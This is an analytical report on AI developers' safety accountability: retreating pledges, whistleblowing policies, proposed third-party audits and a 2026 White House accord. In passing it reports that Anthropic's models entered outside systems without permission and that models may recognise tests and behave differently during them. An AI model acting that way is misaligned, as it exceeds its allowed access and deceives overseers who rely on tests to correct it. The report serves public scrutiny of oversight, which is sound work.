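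The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Whistleblowing policies help outsiders judge whether they would learn of problems inside a company. In 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers that had published its policy. The 2026 index assesses separately whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and whether staff feel able to use it. Meta's policy received reasonable marks for quality, but the reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developers Z.ai,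 Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

A good policy for reporting concerns is weaker evidence than a record of what happened to the people who used it. In 2024, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports its hotline had received and whether the company had disciplined anyone for using it. Every developer could answer those questions publicly.

### What an audit would need

Third-party auditors, who examine a developer's models or conduct from outside, could check claims that the scorecards include without verification. Brundage and colleagues want these auditors to examine whole companies, including models used internally and how managers make safety decisions. Miles Brundage has inside knowledge from OpenAI, which he left in 2024, but he also has a stake in the idea because he now works for an organisation that promotes such audits.

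The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which is the best current practice. The researchers recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at that level would see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

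Auditors would need access to staff, governance records and figures on how a company allocates its computing power, as well as to its models. An auditor with those figures could have established how much computing power the Superalignment team received, which outsiders could work out only by comparing anonymous accounts. METR had many of the agents' transcripts in 2026, but the terms of its investigation excluded OpenAI's own inquiry.

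Auditors must also be free to publish unwelcome conclusions. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies need to keep some details secret, so they suggest a redacted public report and a full version for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A public list of the subjects it had redacted would help readers tell whether it was protecting trade secrets or its reputation.

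An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties and use standard terms, so that a developer could not shop around for a favourable auditor. They would also make people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. For example, a levy on all developers could fund audits without letting any developer choose its own auditor.

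The dismissal of METR's contact suggests that employees who help auditors need protection too. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, but that would not necessarily save the job of an employee who answered their questions. The audit contract could state what employees may share and forbid the company from punishing them for it.

Even an honest auditor with full access would face some problems. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently during them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

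### The White House accord

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

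On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

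The accord creates no legal duties. Donald Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors, form their internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but only to "aim to" have a board committee meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

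Companies will choose their auditors a month before they must settle the standards they will be audited against. Starting early could let auditors help improve the standards. But if a company writes weak standards, its auditor could truthfully report that the company meets them. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors set their own criteria.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. The December dates make the accord more precise. But its terms are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies whose main business is building frontier models. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish their findings.

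Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but Brundage and colleagues raise the same problem. They recommend a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Hiring an auditor is much easier for a company than letting one examine everything and publish what it finds, so meeting the deadline will be weak evidence of sincerity. The contract terms would be much better evidence, especially those on what the auditor may see and whether the company can dismiss it over a bad report. The accord could still make a difference at the least careful companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so forming one by the end of the year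 would be a real change.

### The penalty for disclosure

Companies that disclose more can look worse than companies that disclose nothing. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Mascellino lists none from Google, xAI or Nvidia. Those companies may be better at containing their models, or they may disclose less, and readers cannot tell which from a count of published incidents.

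*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies and found that 32 of the world's 100 largest did not acknowledge any AI risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed at the time. Saeri and colleagues caution that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk without doing anything about it.

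A company can have good reason to keep quiet, because plaintiffs and regulators can use its disclosures against it. Investors may not reward candour either. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

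Scorecards encourage disclosure, since Wang and colleagues gave no points for undisclosed work. But a low score harms a company much less than a lawsuit. Compulsory reporting would reduce the disadvantage of being candid, because rivals would have to report as well. It can also change conduct. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report their emissions.

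A company that can still choose whether to disclose an incident will compare the cost of disclosure with the risk of hiding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure costs $10 million in fines and lost business, while a cover-up that is discovered costs $30 million. If the company expects a 20% chance of discovery, hiding the incident costs $6 million on average, which is less than disclosing it. Disclosure is cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

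Gag clauses lower that chance, while protected employees and well-informed auditors raise it. Courts and regulators can also be more lenient about incidents that companies report promptly than about those they conceal. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies partly on the company's own reports, will be an early test of whether they do.
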